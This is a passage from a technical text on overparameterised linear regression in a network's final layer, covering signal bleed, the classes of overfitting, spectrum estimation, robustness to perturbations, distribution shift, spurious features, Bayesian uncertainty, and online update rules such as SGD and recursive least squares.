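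The tail may also supply more penalty than the problem needs. For 10 features of variance 1, the best ridge penalty is 10σ²/r², which is 2.5 here, but the tail supplies 10. Any positive explicit penalty therefore makes the fit worse, and the best explicit penalty is about −5, which lowers the excess risk from 0.033 to 0.029. Tsigler and Bartlett show that negative penalties can help when the variances drop sharply to a plateau and there is little noise. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* derives a similar rule for data padded with pure noise, where the best explicit penalty is the best total penalty minus what the noise supplies. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) also reports the effect in some two-layer networks. A negative penalty is risky, though, because the error becomes very large if the penalty nearly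 cancels the smallest eigenvalue of ΦΦᵀ. Halving the scale of the weak features is safer, and it reduces the tail's penalty to 2.5 and the excess risk to 0.027.

### Signal bleed and contamination

In *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019) ask how well any exact fit could do, even one chosen with knowledge of the true weights. For Gaussian features with any covariance, the lowest possible error from noise averages σ²n/(p − n − 1), the same value already given for equal variances. With ten times as many features as examples, this minimum is about 0.11σ² on average, however large the dataset. The width has to grow faster than the number of examples for the error from noise to vanish.

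Muthukumar and colleagues use waves as features to explain why the minimum-norm solution often does much worse than this. Suppose the training inputs are n evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, and the features are a constant and waves with 1, 2, 3 and more cycles over that interval. The waves with n, 2n, 3n and so on cycles have the same value as the constant at every training point. In signal processing, such waves are called aliases. If the target is a constant, the constant feature and its aliases fit the training data equally well, and the minimum-norm solution divides the weight equally among all of them. Muthukumar and colleagues call the true feature's loss of weight "signal bleed". The weight on the aliases causes errors between the training points, which they call "signal contamination".

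If the features have different variances, the solution divides the weight in proportion to variance. Let the true feature have variance μ and its aliases variances a₁, a₂, … with total A. Then

fraction of the signal that survives = μ/(μ + A)

contamination = √(a₁² + a₂² + …)/(μ + A).

With μ = 1 and 1,000 aliases of variance 0.0001, survival is 0.91, as in the worked example, and contamination is 0.003. With equal variances, survival falls to 0.001 and contamination rises to 0.03. Dividing the weight among many features destroys the signal but also makes noise harmless, so the features must be weighted towards the true signal before training. Muthukumar and colleagues link survival to the effective rank r and contamination to R.

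They describe a ridge penalty in the same terms. It is equivalent to adding n extra features, one for each training example, that are zero on every new input. Weight that bleeds into these features causes no contamination.

In simulations with independent features of equal variance, the error again approached that of the null predictor as the layer widened. But the error kept falling beyond p = n in another simulation with 10 examples, where every feature had mean 1 and variance 0.01 and the target was a constant plus noise. The average of these features is a strong direction. Its mean square and the total variance of the tail both grow in proportion to p, so about 99.9% of the signal survives at any width, while the noise spreads over more directions as p grows. Width helps in the previous section's hidden-variable model for the same reason, because each new feature also strengthens the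 directions useful for prediction.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar and colleagues sort learning methods by the limit of their total squared error, including noise, as n grows. Overfitting is benign if the limit is σ², tempered if it is finite but larger, and catastrophic if the error grows without bound. For unpenalised regression with infinitely many features, which of these occurs depends on how fast the variances μᵢ decay.

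If the variances follow a power law, μᵢ = i^(−α) with α > 1, the total error tends to ασ² and the overfitting is tempered. This is because the effective rank r_k is about k/(α − 1), so it reaches bn only when k is proportional to n, and the term k/n does not go to zero. If the variances decay as fast as i^(−log i), the overfitting is catastrophic. When the covariance stays the same as n grows, overfitting is benign only if the variances decay at a very particular rate. Among variances of the form 1/(i^α ln^β(i + 1)), Bartlett and colleagues find benign overfitting only for α = 1 and β > 1.

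Overfitting can be benign for a wider range of feature variances when the layer widens as the data grow. Bartlett and colleagues consider variances that decay exponentially, with a small equal variance ε added in each of p directions. Overfitting is then benign if p grows faster than the number of training examples n and the total added variance pε grows more slowly than n, as long as pε is not exponentially small in n. The variances in the worked example have this form.

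The limits for power laws come from an approximation borrowed from statistical physics, but simulations with exact power-law variances matched them closely. Similarly, when Mallinar and colleagues trained wide residual networks to fit flipped labels on photographs of animals and vehicles, the test error levelled off above zero as the training set grew. On images of street numbers, networks whose training stopped early were close to benign, while those trained until they fit every label were tempered. In the regression theory, any fixed positive ridge penalty also makes the fit benign.

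For someone choosing a width, the size of the excess risk matters more than the class of overfitting. Kernels that describe infinitely wide ReLU networks have α = 1 + 1/d for inputs on a d-dimensional surface, so the excess risk tends to σ²/d. That may be acceptable for d = 50 but is not for d = 2.

### Stored and expressed noise

Training error is zero for every exact fit, so it cannot be used to tell which class a layer belongs to. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, November 2026), which is mainly about classification, proposes a measure that can. The paper separates the label noise that a trained model stores from the noise that affects its predictions on new inputs. Nikolaou proves that all exact fits store the same amount of label noise, n times the entropy of the label given the input. The noise that affects predictions is measured by expressed information,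 which is the entropy of the prediction at a new input over random draws of the training sample. It is zero if every sample leads to the same prediction.

In one test, five methods fitted 4,096 examples almost perfectly, although 15% of the labels were wrong on average. Their excess error ranged from 0.1% to 13%. Their expressed information ranged from 0.007 to 0.66 bits, and ranking the methods by it gave the same order as ranking them by excess error. For minimum-norm regression, the corresponding quantity is the variance term for which Bartlett and colleagues derived bounds.

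A simple check that needs no extra labels is to fit the layer separately on two halves of the data and compare the predictions on unlabelled inputs. For squared error, half the mean squared difference estimates the variance of a fit to n/2 examples. On 15 datasets with noisy labels, Nikolaou used disagreement between halves to choose among overparameterised models. The chosen models' extra error over the best model was 60% lower than with a single held-out set, and about the same as with five-fold cross-validation, which took four times as much computation.

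The check cannot detect signal bleed. In the last row of the table, two fits would agree almost perfectly because both predict close to zero. Nikolaou also finds that the criterion fails when some candidates underfit or when label errors are more common in one class than another.

### Estimating the spectrum from a batch

One can estimate the spectrum without labels by passing m inputs through the lower layers. If the final layer has an unpenalised offset, one first subtracts each feature's mean. Otherwise the means should stay in, because they affect the fit. The eigenvalues of the m × m matrix ΦΦᵀ/m are then the obvious estimates of the largest μᵢ.

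These estimates are poor for the small variances. In the worked example, the true tail has 100,000 directions of variance 0.0001, but a batch of 100 inputs gives 10 eigenvalues scattered around 1 and 90 eigenvalues of about 0.1. The batch concentrates the tail's total variance in those 90 directions, so the estimate of R₁₀ is about 90. No batch can give an effective rank above m, so a batch no larger than the training set can make a harmless tail look dangerous. Having more inputs than features doesn't fully solve the problem, because even with four times as many inputs as features, features of equal variance 1 give eigenvalues from about 0.25 to 2.25. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, found similarly slow convergence for features derived from the gradients of a pretrained image network.

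Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, correct this bias for R₀, which neuroscientists call the participation ratio. When all the features are observed, the uncorrected estimate satisfies roughly

1/estimate ≈ 1/m + 1/R₀.

With R₀ = 40, as in the worked example, a batch of 100 gives about 29. The bias arises because the usual sums pair each example with itself. Leaving those pairs out gives, for features whose means stay in,

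R₀ ≈ Σ_{i≠j} GᵢᵢGⱼⱼ / Σ_{i≠j} Gᵢⱼ², where G = ΦΦᵀ.

Chun and colleagues tested their correction on the 4,096 features in the last layer of the language model Llama 3, using up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. The uncorrected estimate was far too low for small samples, and the corrected estimate was much less sensitive to sample size.

To estimate R_k for the tail, one can find the k strongest directions on one batch, remove them from the features of a second batch and apply the same formula to what remains. The first batch has to be large. In the worked example, a first batch of 100 inputs leaves about 9% of each strong direction's variance after the removal, and the estimate of R₁₀ is about 1,400. With 10,000 inputs, the estimate is about 99,000.

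For a given training set there is a shortcut that avoids the spectrum altogether. Wei and colleagues use a result from random matrix theory to estimate κ from K = ΦΦᵀ + λI, the matrix that also gives the leave-one-out errors. Combining their relation with the risk formula above gives the noise cost as well:

κ ≈ 1/tr(K⁻¹)

noise cost ≈ σ²[n·tr(K⁻²)/(tr K⁻¹)² − 1],

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. In the worked example, K has about 90 eigenvalues near 10 and 10 near 110. These give κ = 0.11 and a noise cost of 0.09σ², in agreement with the values computed from the true spectrum.

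### Readings that argue against more width

Before widening a layer, one can compute κ and the error due to noise on the same examples, first with all the current features and then with a random half of them. The remaining quantity to measure is the variance along the strongest directions, using separate inputs.

The clearest warning sign is κ growing faster with width than the variance of the directions that carry the signal, because the new features then mostly take weight away from the useful ones. If κ and those variances grow at the same rate, signal bleed stays constant and extra width can still reduce the error from fitting noise. Once that error is a few hundredths of σ², more width helps little.

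If fitting the label noise adds more than σ² to the expected test error, the layer is close to an interpolation threshold, whatever the ratio of p to n. A slightly wider layer may still be close to the threshold, especially if the new features add only a few strong directions, so a ridge penalty is usually the easier remedy.

The spectrum alone doesn't show which directions the target depends on. The regression can't learn any part of the target that depends on directions with variance far below κ, and that part counts as noise in the risk formula. Wei and colleagues found that the variances decayed more slowly in pretrained image networks than in randomly initialised ones, which gave the pretrained networks a higher effective dimension. They still predicted better, because the target lay mostly along their high-variance directions. Across five pairs of networks and datasets, the correlation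 between a spectrum-based prediction of the error and the actual error ranged from 0.08 to 0.98. For generalised cross-validation, a close relative of the leave-one-out method that also uses the labels, the correlation was never below 0.97. If a wider layer looks better by effective rank but not by cross-validated error, the cross-validated error is the better guide.

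## Failures that average test error does not show

Cross-validation estimates the average error on inputs that resemble the training data. Two layers with the same cross-validated error can respond very differently to slightly altered inputs, inputs from a new source, or a minority of unusual cases. A low average error also does not make a layer's uncertainty estimates reliable. Extra width helps with some of these problems and makes others worse, and a ridge penalty tuned on average error rarely removes them.

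### Small changes to the input

Suppose an adversary adds a vector of length at most δ to the features of a new input. The prediction changes by at most δ‖ŵ‖, and by exactly that much when the added vector points along the weights. The largest possible squared error is therefore

(|y − ŵ·φ| + δ‖ŵ‖)².

*Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) shows that when an attacker can shift each input by up to δ, the average squared error is always between S and 2S, where S is the ordinary average squared error plus δ²‖ŵ‖² and ŵ is the fitted weight vector. The weight norm therefore measures sensitivity to such attacks, and it can be computed without running one.

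For independent Gaussian features of variance 1, the average of ‖ŵ‖² past the threshold is r²n/p + σ²n/(p − n − 1). The table continues the earlier example with n = 100, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25. Its last two columns give the extra error δ²‖ŵ‖², first for a fixed δ = 0.5 and then for δ = √p/10, which is a tenth of the typical length of a feature vector.

| Width p | Excess risk, no penalty | Squared weight norm | Extra error, δ = 0.5 | Extra error, δ = √p/10 |
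|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.26 | 1.26 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 110 | 2.87 | 3.69 | 0.92 | 4.06 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 1.28 |

The widest layer is the safest against a change of fixed length, but it is worse than the layer with 50 features against a change proportional to the length of the feature vector. In the proportional case, the extra error never falls below (r² + σ²)n/100, which is 1.25 here and grows with the number of examples. The lower layers determine which column applies, because they control how far a small change in the raw input moves the features.

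An adversary who can change every feature by up to δ does more damage, since they can move the prediction by δ times the sum of the absolute weights. In Ribeiro and Schön's simulations, this sum was about 0.8√p times the weight norm at width p. The sum was therefore about 9.8 at a width of 200 and 9.0 at 1,000, so increasing the width barely reduced the damage.

Ribeiro and Schön also construct a case in which width lowers the ordinary error but raises the error under attack. Each of the p features is the target divided by √p, plus noise of variance 1/p. The best weights all equal 1/√p and have an ordinary error of only 1/p, but changing every feature by δ moves the prediction by δ√p. With 10,000 features, a δ of 0.01 moves it by a full standard deviation of the target. However, the typical size of a feature is then about 0.014, so a change of 0.01 is large by comparison. Ribeiro and Schön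 acknowledge that the worst results come from mismatches of this kind between the size of the change and the size of the features. In a related simulation, the sum of absolute weights grew with width under every ridge penalty they tried. The lasso, which penalises that sum directly, stopped the growth.

Exact fits can be fragile even when the targets have no noise. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) studies attacks that change the inputs only at right angles to the true weights, which leaves the correct answer the same. With five features per example, r² = 1 and δ = 0.4, the paper's formula gives the exact fit an error of 1.05 under attack, compared with 1 for the null predictor. The best ridge penalty lowers this to 0.98, although it raises the ordinary excess risk from 0.80 to 0.88. The attack can exploit only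 the part of the learned weights at right angles to the true ones, and the penalty shrinks that part faster than it loses signal. Cross-validation on ordinary error would choose no penalty for such data.

Benign overfitting can make a layer extremely sensitive to small input changes. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) proves that, unless the noise is very small, the minimum-norm fit's error under adversarial attack grows without limit while its ordinary excess risk goes to zero. Fitting the noise through a tail of total variance T_k requires a squared weight norm of at least about nσ²/T_k. T_k must be small compared with n to preserve the signal, so the norm is large.

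In the earlier example with 10 strong directions and 100,000 weak ones, the true weights have a squared norm of 1, and a fit to 100 examples has a squared norm of about 3.2. With 1,000 examples, the excess risk falls from 0.033 to 0.005, but the fit's squared norm rises to about 26. A ridge penalty of 90 reduces the squared norm to about 1.1 but raises the excess risk to 0.011. The penalty works well here because the variances drop abruptly after the tenth direction. Hao and Zhang prove that when the variances and the true weights both decline slowly and the noise is moderate, any ridge penalty that keeps the error under attack small makes the ordinary excess risk many times larger than that of the exact fit.

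Choosing a different exact fit does not solve the problem either. Peng and Yang (2026) prove in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* that, for smooth functions of a fixed number of inputs, every method that fits noisy targets exactly or almost exactly is worse under attack than the best method without this constraint. An adversary can move a new input onto the noisiest training example within reach, and a larger dataset puts more examples within reach. Fits that leave enough training error avoid this disadvantage. In classification, however, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that linear classifiers trained on attacked examples can fit noisy labels and still be nearly optimal against moderate attacks.

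For regression, a ridge penalty or early stopping reduces the sensitivity to adversarial perturbations but does not remove it. Tuning the penalty or stopping time has to use the error under attack, or at least the ordinary error plus δ²‖ŵ‖², where δ is the size of the perturbation and ŵ is the fitted weight vector.

### Inputs from a different source

Training leaves the weights unchanged in directions where the examples do not vary. This does not affect the test error if inputs from the original source never vary in these directions either. If new inputs have variance v along such a direction, the error increases by v times the squared difference between the true weight and the initial one. A ridge penalty eventually shrinks the initial weight to zero, but neither it nor early stopping can recover the true weight, because the training examples contain no information about it.

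Directions with little variance in the training data carry a similar risk. If one of the 100,000 weak directions in the example has a true weight of 1, it adds only 0.0001 to the ordinary error, because its variance is 0.0001, and the layer learns about a thousandth of the weight. If the variance rises to 1 in new inputs, this direction alone adds an error of about 1, as much as the null predictor makes on the entire original signal.

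A shift also changes the cost of having fitted noise. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, consider a shift that multiplies the variance of the k strong directions by α and the variance of the tail by β. If the original features allow benign overfitting, noise then adds, up to constant factors,

σ²(αk/n + βn/R_k).

A wide tail limits the harm from changes in the tail at test time. Suppose there are 100 training examples, 10 strong directions and 1,000 tail directions of equal variance. A tenfold increase in the tail's variance then raises the error from fitting label noise of variance σ² from 0.2σ² to 1.1σ². With 100,000 tail directions, the same increase raises it only from 0.101σ² to 0.11σ². The strong directions contribute 0.1σ² to this error however wide the layer is, so an increase in their variance does the same damage in a wide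 layer as in a narrow one.

The same shift can help at one width and hurt at another. In a simulation with 60 examples and 10 strong directions, Mallinar and colleagues doubled the variance of the strong directions and cut the variance of the tail to a tenth. Excess risk was lower on the shifted inputs than on the original ones just past the threshold, but higher at much larger widths. Wider layers were still the better choice, because excess risk fell with width on both kinds of input.

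They also fitted minimum-norm classifiers to small photographs. Blurring the test images reduced the variance of their features and improved accuracy, whereas adding noise increased the variance in the tail and lowered accuracy. More overparameterised classifiers performed better under both changes. Three-layer networks matched the theory when their inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples, and the width of the hidden layers made no difference. Adding units to a final layer may therefore not give the protection that the linear theory attributes to width if the inputs are low-dimensional.

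Unlabelled inputs from the new source are enough to detect much of this. Comparing their variance in each direction with that of the training inputs gives estimates of α and β. One can also compute how much of each new feature vector lies outside the span of the training examples, and compare this with ordinary held-out inputs. But one needs labels to find out whether the target depends on the unfamiliar directions. A ridge penalty reduces the error from noise, but it also shrinks any signal in the weak directions, and a penalty tuned on the old inputs may be wrong for the new ones.

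### Spurious features

A spurious feature, such as the background of a photograph, is correlated with the target in the training data but does not determine it. If the final layer relies on such a feature, it fails on the minority of inputs where the correlation does not hold. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), using images of birds, most of which showed waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. They passed the output of a frozen image network through a layer of random features and trained only the final layer, giving more weight to examples with the rarer combinations of bird and background.

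The error on the worst group was lowest, at 26.6%, with just 90 random features. Layers wide enough to fit all the training data had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%, although their average error was lower. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a whole network to recognise hair colour in photographs of faces, widening it raised the worst-group error from 25.6% to over 60%. Both experiments used cross-entropy, but squared error gives the same result in a simple case.

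Let the target y be 1 or −1. A core feature equals y plus noise of variance 1, and a spurious feature equals y for 95% of the examples and −y for the remaining 5%, the minority group. If the layer has only these two features, weighting the minority examples so that both groups count equally gives a least-squares coefficient of 0.5 on the core feature and zero on the spurious one. About 16% of predictions in each group then have the wrong sign.

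If we add a long tail of very weak features, the layer can fit every example exactly. The weighting then has no effect, because it multiplies errors that are all zero. The tail acts like a small ridge penalty in an unweighted regression, and the minimum-norm fit gives the core feature a coefficient of about 0.16 and the spurious one about 0.76. Only 5% of its predictions on new inputs have the wrong sign, but these include almost every minority case. Sagawa and colleagues attribute the preference for the spurious feature to memorisation. A fit based on that feature has to memorise only the minority examples, while a fit based on the noisy core feature has to memorise a fraction of all the examples, which takes larger weights.

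A ridge penalty makes the weighting effective again by preventing an exact fit, and stopping early should do the same. With 10,000 random features on the bird images, worst-group error was lowest with a strong penalty that left some training error, but average error was lowest with almost no penalty, so tuning the penalty on average error leaves worst-group error high. Discarding majority examples until the groups were equal in size worked better. On the face photographs, a wide network trained on the 3.4% of the data that remained had a worst-group error of 15.1%, and its average error of 11.1% was no worse than that of the best small network.

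Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, later found that without group labels, larger networks did not worsen worst-group performance and sometimes improved it. This is compatible with the results of Sagawa and colleagues, in which greater width cancelled the benefit of weighting. Without weighting, they found a worst-group error of about 44% on the bird images at every width. Weighting requires group labels, so this loss does not arise for a practitioner who lacks them.

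Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, studied minimum-norm regression on two groups whose inputs have the same distribution but whose targets follow different rules. Extra width always reduced the minority group's error with random features, but increased it in plain linear regression with little noise. Their model has no spurious feature, so these results do not contradict the bird experiment. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) shows that ridge regression on random projections can amplify differences in error even between two groups of the same size.

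A ridge penalty can create a reliance on spurious features. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, assume that the target depends linearly on core features that the model observes without error. Under this assumption, unpenalised least squares with more examples than features does not rely on the spurious features on average. Adding a penalty introduces some reliance, and the penalty with the lowest ordinary test error lies in a range where the reliance still grows with the penalty. They also show that regression on random features behaves like ridge regression on the raw inputs, with a penalty that depends on the width, so the reliance can appear even without an explicit penalty.

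The most direct check is to measure the error in each group, which requires group labels only on the test set. Bombari and Mondelli's measure is an alternative when one can edit the inputs. It combines the spurious part of one input with the core part of an unrelated one. For example, a truck could be placed in front of the background from a picture of a boat. Any covariance between the output and the boat picture's label must then come from the background.

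### Noise and uncertainty

When there are fewer features than examples, the sum of squared training residuals divided by n − p estimates the noise variance. An exact fit has zero residuals whatever the noise, so they contain no information about it. A ridge penalty makes the residuals nonzero, but they are still too small. In the earlier case with two examples and λ = 1, the mean squared residual is 0.70 and the mean squared left-out error is 5.

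Errors on left-out data are a better basis for error bars, although they combine noise with excess risk. One can estimate the noise alone by measuring the target twice for the same inputs and taking half the mean squared difference. Neither method shows which new inputs have the most uncertain predictions.

A Bayesian final layer gives each prediction its own variance. It treats the weights as independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance τ² before training, and then updates this distribution using the data. The mean prediction is the ridge prediction with λ = σ²/τ², and the variance of a new target is

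σ² + σ²φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹φ.

In the model with equal variances, τ² is r²/p, which gives the best ridge penalty derived earlier. The second term is the uncertainty about the weights. With the same two examples and σ² = τ² = 1, training reduces this term from 6 to 1.5 for the input (1, 1, 2), which lies in the span of the examples. For (1, 1, 0), which lies mostly outside the span, the term falls only from 2 to 1.5. The variance can therefore be used to detect unfamiliar directions, unlike the ordinary ridge prediction.

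In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) prove that this kind of approximation, even when applied only to the last layer, prevents ReLU classifiers from becoming arbitrarily confident far from the training data. It also takes little extra computation. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that one version can be added to a trained network without retraining, and that another gives its predictive distribution in a single pass.

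According to the same review, the main weakness of a Bayesian final layer is that it treats the features as certain. If the lower layers map an unfamiliar input to familiar features, the variance stays small. Dropout, another way to estimate uncertainty, has the same limitation when applied only to the final layer, and it then recovers only part of the benefit of an ensemble of whole networks.

The variance also depends on σ² and τ², which one usually has to estimate. The standard estimates are the values that make the observed targets most probable. Given the features, the model's covariance matrix for the targets is τ²ΦΦᵀ + σ²I. In a very wide layer with independent features of variance 1, ΦΦᵀ is close to p times the identity matrix, so one can estimate little more from the targets than the sum τ²p + σ². One then cannot separate signal from noise, and if the estimate of σ² is too low, the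 layer will be overconfident on familiar inputs. Strong directions make the separation easier because they make the eigenvalues of ΦΦᵀ unequal.

Choosing the features by the same criterion may also help. In simulations, *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) found advantages in training the whole network this way over adding a Bayesian layer to already trained features. Even then, once σ², τ² and the features are fixed, the variance does not depend on the training targets, so it cannot show that the relation between features and target is nonlinear or has changed since training.

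A ridge penalty or early stopping improves the predictions but provides no error bars, and tuning either on squared error does not ensure that σ² and τ² are right. The practical test is to count how many held-out targets fall inside their 90% intervals. This should be done separately for each group and source of inputs, because the overall figure can be close to 90% even when the intervals are far too narrow for a minority group or a new source.

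## Choosing an update rule for a stream of examples

When examples arrive one at a time, the final layer needs a rule for updating its weights after each one. If the lower layers stay frozen and every example comes from the same distribution, this rule determines how much computation each example takes and whether the error still peaks when the number of examples passes the width.

### Three rules and their costs

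The usual rules all start from the prediction error on the new example, e = y − w·φ. One-pass SGD moves the weights along the feature vector:

w ← w + ηeφ.

Engineers call this rule least mean squares. Peng and Vidal (2025), in *Mathematics of Continual Learning*, trace it to a single-layer network that Widrow and Hoff proposed in 1960. They regard it as an early method for learning without forgetting, because it corrects the newest error with the smallest possible change to the weights. Normalised least mean squares (NLMS) divides the step by the squared length of the feature vector:

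w ← w + γeφ/‖φ‖².

Recursive least squares (RLS) stores a p × p matrix P alongside the weights and uses it to set the direction and length of each step:

g = Pφ/(1 + φᵀPφ)

w ← w + eg

P ← P − g(Pφ)ᵀ.

P starts as a multiple of the identity matrix and shrinks in the directions that the examples cover. RLS therefore takes smaller steps in those directions than in directions the examples have not covered.

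| Rule | Multiplications per example | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass SGD | About 2p | p |
| NLMS | About 3p | p |
| RLS | About 2p² | About p² |

At a width of 1,000, P takes 8 megabytes in double precision. At 100,000, it takes 80 gigabytes, and each example requires about 20 billion multiplications, compared with 200,000 for SGD. Extra outputs add little to the memory and computation RLS needs because they all share P. While there are fewer examples than features, a more efficient exact method is to store the examples and the inverse of the n × n matrix ΦΦᵀ + λI. For 1,000 examples at a width of 100,000, this means storing about 100 million numbers instead of 10 billion.

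The two examples from the first section, with features (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and targets 3 and 0, show that the rules treat old data differently. Starting from zero with γ = 1, NLMS fits the first example with the weights (1.5, 0, 1.5). Fitting the second example changes the weights to (1.5, −0.75, 0.75), which predict 2.25 for the first example instead of 3. RLS ends at (1.125, −0.375, 0.75) if it starts from P = I, which is the ridge solution for λ = 1. If it starts from a very large P, it ends close to the minimum-norm solution (2, −1, 1), which fits both examples.

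### Step size and width

After an SGD step, the error on the example just used is

(1 − η‖φ‖²)e.

The step reduces this error only if η is below 2/‖φ‖². If the p features have mean 0 and variance 1, ‖φ‖² is about p, so the limit is about 2/p, which is 0.002 at a width of 1,000 and 0.00002 at a width of 100,000. A step size of 0.001 therefore removes almost all of the error at the smaller width but multiplies it by about −99 at the larger one.

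The damage is not confined to the current example. For independent Gaussian features of variance 1, the average excess risk E changes with each step according to

E ← [1 − 2η + η²(p + 2)]E + η²σ²p.

The term −2η is the progress the step makes. The terms in η² arise because a step along φ also disturbs the weights in directions unrelated to the error, and a wider layer has more of these directions. The excess risk converges only if η is below 2/(p + 2). With η = 0.001 and 100,000 features, the risk grows by about 10% per example and doubles every seven or eight examples.

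With a step size of η = c/p, where c is between 0 and 2, the excess risk of a wide layer approaches a floor of about cσ²/(2 − c), and its distance from the floor shrinks by a factor of e every p/(c(2 − c)) examples. The floor is therefore independent of width, but learning time is still proportional to width. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019) derives a floor of the same form for a linear network in which K redundant units feed one output and only the first layer trains. Each unit takes its own step, so c is K times the step size, and adding units without reducing the step size raises the error.

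NLMS doesn't need its step size retuned when the width changes, because each update multiplies the error on the current example by 1 − γ at any width. Setting γ = 0.5 halves that error whether there are 1,000 features or 100,000. Dividing all features by √p and using plain SGD has the same effect on average, but NLMS also handles individual inputs with unusually large ‖φ‖. Adding a small constant to ‖φ‖² prevents very large updates when an input's features are all close to zero.

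Normalisation doesn't speed up learning along weak directions. NLMS needs roughly T/(γμ) examples to learn a direction of variance μ, where T is the total variance of the features. In the earlier example with 10 directions of variance 1 and 100,000 of variance 0.0001, T is 20. With γ = 0.5, a strong direction takes about 40 examples and a weak one about 400,000. RLS largely removes this difference, because P rescales the directions. This can help when the weak directions contain signal, but slow learning is an advantage when they contain only noise.

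### RLS on a growing dataset

The ridge solution for the examples so far is A⁻¹b, where A is λI plus the sum of φφᵀ over those examples and b is the sum of yφ. A new example adds its φφᵀ to A, and the Sherman–Morrison identity then gives the RLS update for A⁻¹. If RLS starts from w = 0 and P = I/λ, then after every example P equals A⁻¹ and w equals the ridge solution. Peng and Vidal prove this for a more general version with a forgetting factor, which matters when the data change over time.

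The results for a fixed dataset therefore apply to RLS at every step, with n equal to the number of examples seen so far. The table shows the excess risk as examples arrive for a layer with 1,000 independent Gaussian features of variance 1, signal strength r² = 1 and noise variance σ² = 0.25. It compares RLS with λ close to zero, RLS with λ = σ²p/r² = 250 (the best ridge penalty for this model), and SGD with two step sizes.

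| Examples so far | RLS, tiny λ | RLS, λ = 250 | SGD, η = 1/p | SGD, η = 0.2/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 900 | 2.37 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| 990 | 27.5 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 1,100 | 2.53 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

With a tiny λ, the layer's test error rises sharply to a peak as examples arrive, then falls. Widening the layer only delays the peak, which comes after about 100,000 examples for a layer with 100,000 features. Long after the peak, the excess risk is about σ²p/n, so extra features raise it unless they add information about the target.

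With λ = 250 the error falls steadily, and because the best penalty doesn't depend on n, one starting value suits the whole stream. λ = 1 is too small, because the excess risk still reaches nearly 4 at the threshold. Changing λ later requires a new matrix inverse, so it makes sense to estimate the best value on a first batch, for example by the leave-one-out method, before starting RLS. However, when the features have unequal variances, the best penalty may change as examples arrive.

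A tiny λ also makes rounding errors worse, because P then starts with very large entries and each update subtracts one large number from another. Peng and Vidal warn that RLS is prone to numerical errors and that features from pretrained networks, which tend to have large condition numbers, can amplify them. Truncated decompositions of the feature matrix are one remedy.

SGD has no peak at either step size. The noise in a target enters the weights only through the step ηeφ, and later steps shrink it on average, so the noise is never divided by a small singular value. But SGD uses the data less efficiently. After 2,000 examples, its excess risk with the larger step is twice that of the well-tuned RLS, and it then stays near its floor of 0.25. The smaller step has a floor of 0.03 but takes far longer to reach it.

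### One pass of SGD as a ridge penalty

Averaging the weights over all steps is one way to lower the floor. Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression*, derived a risk bound for this average that holds for any width, even an infinite one. Let μᵢ again be the variances along the principal directions of the features, and let k be the number of directions with variance at least 1/(ηn). For a start at zero and a step size safely below the stability limit, the excess risk is, up to constant factors, at most

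Σ_{i≤k} wᵢ*²/(μᵢη²n²) + Σ_{i>k} μᵢwᵢ*² + σ²(k/n + η²n Σ_{i>k} μᵢ²).

The first sum is the signal not yet learned along the k strong directions, and it shrinks quickly with n. The second is the signal along the weak directions, most of which remains unlearned. The last term is the error due to noise. Another term has the same form, with the signal strength in place of σ², because each SGD step uses a single random example, so the iterates would fluctuate even if the targets were noise-free. Zou and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches up to constants for Gaussian features.

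The noise term has the same form as the one Bartlett and colleagues found for the minimum-norm solution, with 1/η in place of T_k, the implicit ridge penalty from the tail. One pass of SGD therefore acts roughly like a ridge penalty of 1/η. For Gaussian features, the bound requires η to be below 1/(3T), where T is the total variance, so this penalty is always more than 3T, or 3p if each of the p features has variance 1. With clean targets the best penalty is far smaller, so one pass of SGD shrinks the signal too much.

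A strong implicit penalty makes noise harmless for many more kinds of features. If the feature variances follow a power law, μᵢ = i^(−α) with α > 1, the excess risk of averaged SGD goes to zero, whereas the minimum-norm fit keeps a fixed share of the noise. If the variances decay exponentially, SGD's excess risk is of order log(n)/n, while exact fitting is catastrophic. SGD can still overfit, however. In simulations with 2,000 features, Zou and colleagues found one set of variances for which the training error fell below the noise level and the test error was high.

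The drawback is slower learning of the signal. In the example with 10 strong directions and 100,000 weak ones, a step size of 1/120 satisfies the condition. After 100 examples, the averaged weights contain 32% of the strong signal on average, compared with 90% for the minimum-norm solution. After 1,000 examples, the figures are 88% and 99%.

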